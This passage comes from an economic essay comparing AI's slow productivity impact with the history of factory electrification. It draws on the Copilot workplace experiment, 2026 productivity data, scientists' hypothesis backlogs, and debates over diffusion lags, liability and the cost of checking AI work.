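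A comparison of mills comes close to testing Nadella's causal claim. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. So electricity seems to have raised output per worker only where the owners had removed the old steam or water system. But this compares different mills, and the partly electrified ones were much larger than those without electricity, so they may have differed in other ways too.

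Damron then asks why every mill didn't electrify, and finds several barriers:

- **Sunk investment.** Mills that ran only on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to electrify by the next report. A water wheel costs little to run once someone has paid for it, so its owner had less to gain from switching.
- **Finance.** In a separate set of factories outside the textile industry, corporations were more likely to use electricity than partnerships or sole owners. Most of that difference disappears when Damron compares factories in the same industry with similar amounts of capital, so the evidence that a shortage of money held factories back is only suggestive.
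- **Distance.** In the same set, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Between 30 and 70 kilometres there was no advantage.

New mills had an easier choice. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, 117 used electricity from the start. Three of the other 19 had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. North Carolina's textile industry was younger than that of Massachusetts, and by 1929 its cotton mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts.

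### What this implies for AI in offices

Both accounts are probably partly right. It seems that access to cheap power determined when a factory could start electrifying, and reorganisation determined how much it gained. If energy was at most about 3 percent of a typical factory's costs, cheaper energy alone could hardly have raised productivity by 10 percent, so something else in the factory had to change. But where power was cheap, at least some of that change took years rather than the decades David's account would suggest.

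Neither account fully explains the 1920s. If electricity raised output per worker by 10 percent in each factory that adopted it, and another quarter of factories adopted it during the decade, the average would rise by about 2.5 percent, but it actually rose by 72 percent. New factories designed for unit drive probably gained more than converted cotton mills, but higher wages, assembly lines and the economic boom must also have mattered a great deal.

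The dispute matters for Nadella's comparison because AI reaches offices over networks and computers they already have. A company can subscribe to Copilot without waiting for a power line or putting up a new building. If factories had electric power but were slow to redesign around it, this easy access won't help much, and Nadella's 20 to 25 years is plausible. If most factories simply lacked cheap electricity, AI should raise productivity much faster than electricity did. In that case, if offices had gained little by 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release, the need to redesign workflows would be a weak explanation.

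Besides an internet connection, an AI agent needs access to the company's files and permission to act on them, and Nadella's point about legal liability applies here. Offices have less old equipment to write off than cotton mills did, which should make redesign cheaper. But they also have old habits, which at MacroMed were enough to spoil the first attempt even with the new machines in place.

The history of electricity also partly supports Nadella's view that new firms will gain first. New mills mostly started with electricity, while many old ones kept their steam engines and water wheels. But the new mills' main advantage was that they had no old machinery to scrap, so new companies may have a smaller lead over old ones with AI.

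Sellers of electricity had the same commercial interest in redesign that Microsoft has now. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Devine explains that customers needed this help because the gains from unit drive weren't automatic. Detroit Edison was therefore paying for part of the redesign, which is better evidence that it believed redesign was necessary than if it had only told customers to be patient.

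## Generative AI in offices since 2023

The most direct early test of Nadella's argument in offices is an experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* that Copilot cut the time people spent on email, which they could handle alone, but didn't change the time they spent in meetings, which a group has to agree on.

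### The Copilot experiment

At the time, a firm could buy no more than 300 Copilot licences. Each firm in the experiment agreed to hand out at least 50 of them by lottery among a pool of employees at least twice that size, and to stick to the result for six months. The experiment included 7,137 workers. The lottery, which the studies of computers and cotton mills lacked, should have made the workers with and without Copilot alike on average.

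Microsoft's software logged when people opened emails, joined video meetings and edited documents, but the researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote. "Regular users" in the table are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of access | Effect for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of working time free of email, hours a week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
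| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Word documents completed a week | 0.76 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |

The estimate that regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 31 percent, is less certain than the average saving of 1.3 hours. The two figures imply that access turned about 36 percent of workers into regular users. If those workers account for the whole average saving, each saved 1.3 ÷ 0.36, or 3.6 hours. But if people who used Copilot only occasionally also saved time, the figure for regular users is too high.

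Some of the email saving may also come from how the researchers measured it. They counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as email time. Someone who checked the inbox every ten minutes could have a whole morning counted as email time, and would appear to save hours by dealing with it all at once. People with Copilot did group their email into fewer sessions. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, measured only the time spent reading messages and found that access to Copilot saved 12 minutes a week. Fewer interruptions are valuable, but employers may not gain the full 1.3 hours of labour.

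The evidence on documents is less clear. Regular users finished co-written documents about 25 percent sooner, or three days out of twelve, but showed no sign of saving time on documents they wrote alone.

The result for meetings is odd, because people used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, than anywhere else. It could summarise a discussion or tell a latecomer what had happened in the last ten minutes. Dillon and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that nobody could shorten a meeting without persuading everyone else. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which doesn't need anyone's agreement. Another possibility is that meetings became more efficient and people held more of them, but then the kinds of meeting should have changed, and the researchers found little sign of that.

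The firm people worked for explained about 26 percent of the variation in how often they used Copilot, more than any other factor the researchers measured. Their earlier work habits explained 12 percent, and their industry less than 5. At one firm the average worker used it in 6 percent of weeks, and at another in 75 percent. Differences in training and management might explain the gap, but the researchers had no data on either.

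### What the experiment can't settle

These results fit Nadella's causal claim fairly well. People gained where they could change their own steps, and the shared parts of the workflow stayed the same. But he claims that firms gain much more when they redesign the workflow, and no firm in the experiment was in a position to do that. The median participant had one close coworker with Copilot. Results were similar for the half of the sample with more such coworkers, but even in that half, only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average.

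A proper test of Nadella's claim would need four groups of similar firms. Suppose that firms with neither AI nor a new workflow produce 100 units, firms that only add AI produce 103, firms that only redesign their workflow produce 108, and firms that do both produce 120. The separate gains of 3 and 8 would bring output to 111, so the other 9 units come from the combination, which is the effect Nadella claims. The Copilot experiment compared only the first two groups. A survey showing that firms with redesigned workflows do better with AI wouldn't be enough either, because their advantage could come from the redesign alone.

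The experiment didn't measure output. Someone who saves an hour on email might use it to write a better report or to go home earlier, and people with Copilot did spend about 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The result about meetings is unlikely to help the company sell Copilot, though it fits Nadella's argument.

Trials that did measure output are some evidence against a strong version of the claim. Dillon and colleagues cite one in which customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues an hour, and another in which programmers with one completed 26 percent more tasks. In both, the AI helped people do jobs they already had. In these jobs, unlike in corporate forecasting, one person can finish a piece of work without waiting for colleagues. The same was true of the accountant whose spreadsheet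 cut 20 hours of work to 15 minutes.

The experiment is also old by the standards of AI. In 2023 Copilot mostly summarised and drafted text, and weekly use fell from a peak of 55 percent of people with access to about 37 percent. Today's agents can carry out long tasks on their own, so the savings from 2024 are a poor guide to what a firm could gain now. The finding about meetings may hold for longer, because a better model doesn't by itself get colleagues to agree to cancel meetings.

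### Company surveys and productivity figures in 2026

Models had improved by the start of 2026, but 56 percent of chief executives in PwC's January survey reported no benefit from AI. Chief executives may not know how their staff use AI, and many of the savings in the Copilot experiment, such as less time spent on email, would not show up in a company's accounts. The figure also doesn't separate companies that had redesigned their work from those that had only bought licences, so it fits both Nadella's explanation and the simpler one that the tools weren't good enough.

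American labour productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the 1940s. Growth was faster in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But for the year to come out at 2.1 percent, the three quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.6 percent. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and statisticians often revise them.

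AI could be saving many people time without a clear effect on national productivity figures. Suppose 30 percent of American workers each saved 1.3 hours of a 40-hour week, as in the Copilot experiment, and turned all of it into extra output. Their output per hour would rise by about 3 percent, and the national figure by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which other influences on productivity could easily hide. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), for instance, suggested that weak hiring may be holding productivity back.

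In *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace*, Rinehart (July 2026) judged that AI was affecting narrow categories of work but had not yet transformed the wider economy. The J-curve allows a more hopeful reading, in which firms are reorganising and the statistics do not count the value of that work. The 2.1 percent figure is not enough to tell which reading is right.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates how large the gains from a full redesign might be. Furman (2026) believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. Each person would cover the work of three or four, a far bigger change than spending less time on email. This is one person's judgement about one office, and many of Furman's former colleagues disliked an earlier version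 of it. Furman also distinguishes reproducing what the council did from working out what it should do next, and worries about junior staff, who learn by doing the work that AI would take over.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Saving time on one step may just lengthen the queue at the next. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 American and British scientists and studied 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble (2026) notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The scientists also spent substantial time checking AI's output.

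Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 20, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by 12 a month instead of 2. The people who come up with ideas are more productive, but the laboratory makes no more discoveries unless AI also helps it choose better ideas to test. To get the full benefit, it would have to redesign its workflow and make complementary investments, moving people and money into testing. Some of those investments, such as laboratory equipment, take longer to arrive than a software licence.

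Seven hours is much more than the 1.3 in the Copilot experiment, but the numbers aren't comparable because the scientists estimated their own savings, with no control group, and were using much better tools two years later. Many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, but the growing backlog is an awkward finding for the company. It also matches Codreanu's comment in an interview with Gamble that discovery is still limited by the tasks AI may not yet do well.

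### Is the delay in the firms or in the models?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They expect that progress to stay fast, and call AI transformative. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They therefore ask how regulators and researchers could make drug testing faster.

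Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the whole process of adoption could take a century, partly because society now resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions.

Patel, who heard Nadella's forecasting story first-hand, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he called the diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", meaning a comforting excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He borrows a question from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled, experienced immigrants manage to join an economy at once. Patel argues that companies hire people all the time without redesigning anything, and that an AI with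 the abilities of a good employee should be even easier to hire. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy one it liked without the risk of a bad hire.

An AI that could fill a whole job would seriously challenge the comparison with email and electric motors. Those technologies each replaced part of a job, so someone had to rearrange the rest, but this AI would fit into the existing workflow. It might also prevent the problem MacroMed had, where experienced workers kept their old habits on new machines, because a firm could give AI workers new instructions overnight. An AI that understood the firm well enough could also plan the redesign of its workflow.

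Patel doesn't think such an AI exists yet, because current models can't learn on the job. One of Patel's examples is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Engineers could easily train an AI to do this, but every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains a hundred small tasks of this kind. Patel (2026) still held this view in November, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

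Kapoor and colleagues agree with part of this. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. So both sides can explain why AI proves famous theorems while productivity grows by 2 percent a year. But once AI can learn a job, Patel expects firms to adopt it very quickly, while Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to remain the bottleneck.

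The Copilot experiment gives the second view some support. Firms with the same tool used it in anywhere from 6 to 75 percent of weeks, and weak tools alone shouldn't produce such a wide range. But the firms' staff may have had quite different jobs, and frequent use doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. Programming is evidence against that view, because by Nadella's own account developers changed how they worked within months of getting a good enough agent.

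If Patel is right, the date of strong growth depends mainly on AI research. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at everything, by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel (2026) hosted, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, close to the date in the 2040s implied by Nadella's 20 to 25 years. Strong growth around then would therefore not prove Nadella's explanation, because slow progress in AI could also delay growth until then.

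In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concedes that the expectation of gradual change holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. But he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Who is liable, and who checks the work

Unlike a new employee, an AI system can't take responsibility for its work. An immigrant accountant can sign a contract, lose a licence or end up in court, and an immigrant doctor may wait years for permission to practise, however skilled. With AI, as Nadella pointed out, some person or firm must answer for the system, and whoever does will usually want to check its work.

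The time people spend checking an AI's work limits how much it can raise their productivity. If a report takes an analyst ten hours, and an AI drafts it in a minute but the analyst needs two hours to check it, the analyst can produce about five times as many reports. Drafting it in a second would barely raise that number. To produce many more, the analyst would have to spend less time checking, which depends on how far the firm trusts the AI and what the law requires.

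People who expect AI to spread quickly can reasonably reply that firms already answer for their employees' work without redoing all of an experienced accountant's sums. Once an AI had a good record, a firm could check a sample of its work, use a second AI to look for errors, and insure itself against any that were missed. New firms could work this way from the start, much as new cotton mills started with electricity, and take customers from established firms that didn't.

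But a record takes time to build, and a firm that switches to a new model every few months can't be sure the old model's record still applies. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand accountants mostly make different ones, and a second AI may miss the same mistakes as the first. These problems matter more when errors take longer to discover. A programmer can often find mistakes in minutes by running the code. A quarterly forecast takes three months to check, so a company that wanted to check 20 of them before trusting an AI with the job would wait five years. It could test the AI on past quarters instead, provided the model hadn't already learned how those quarters turned out.
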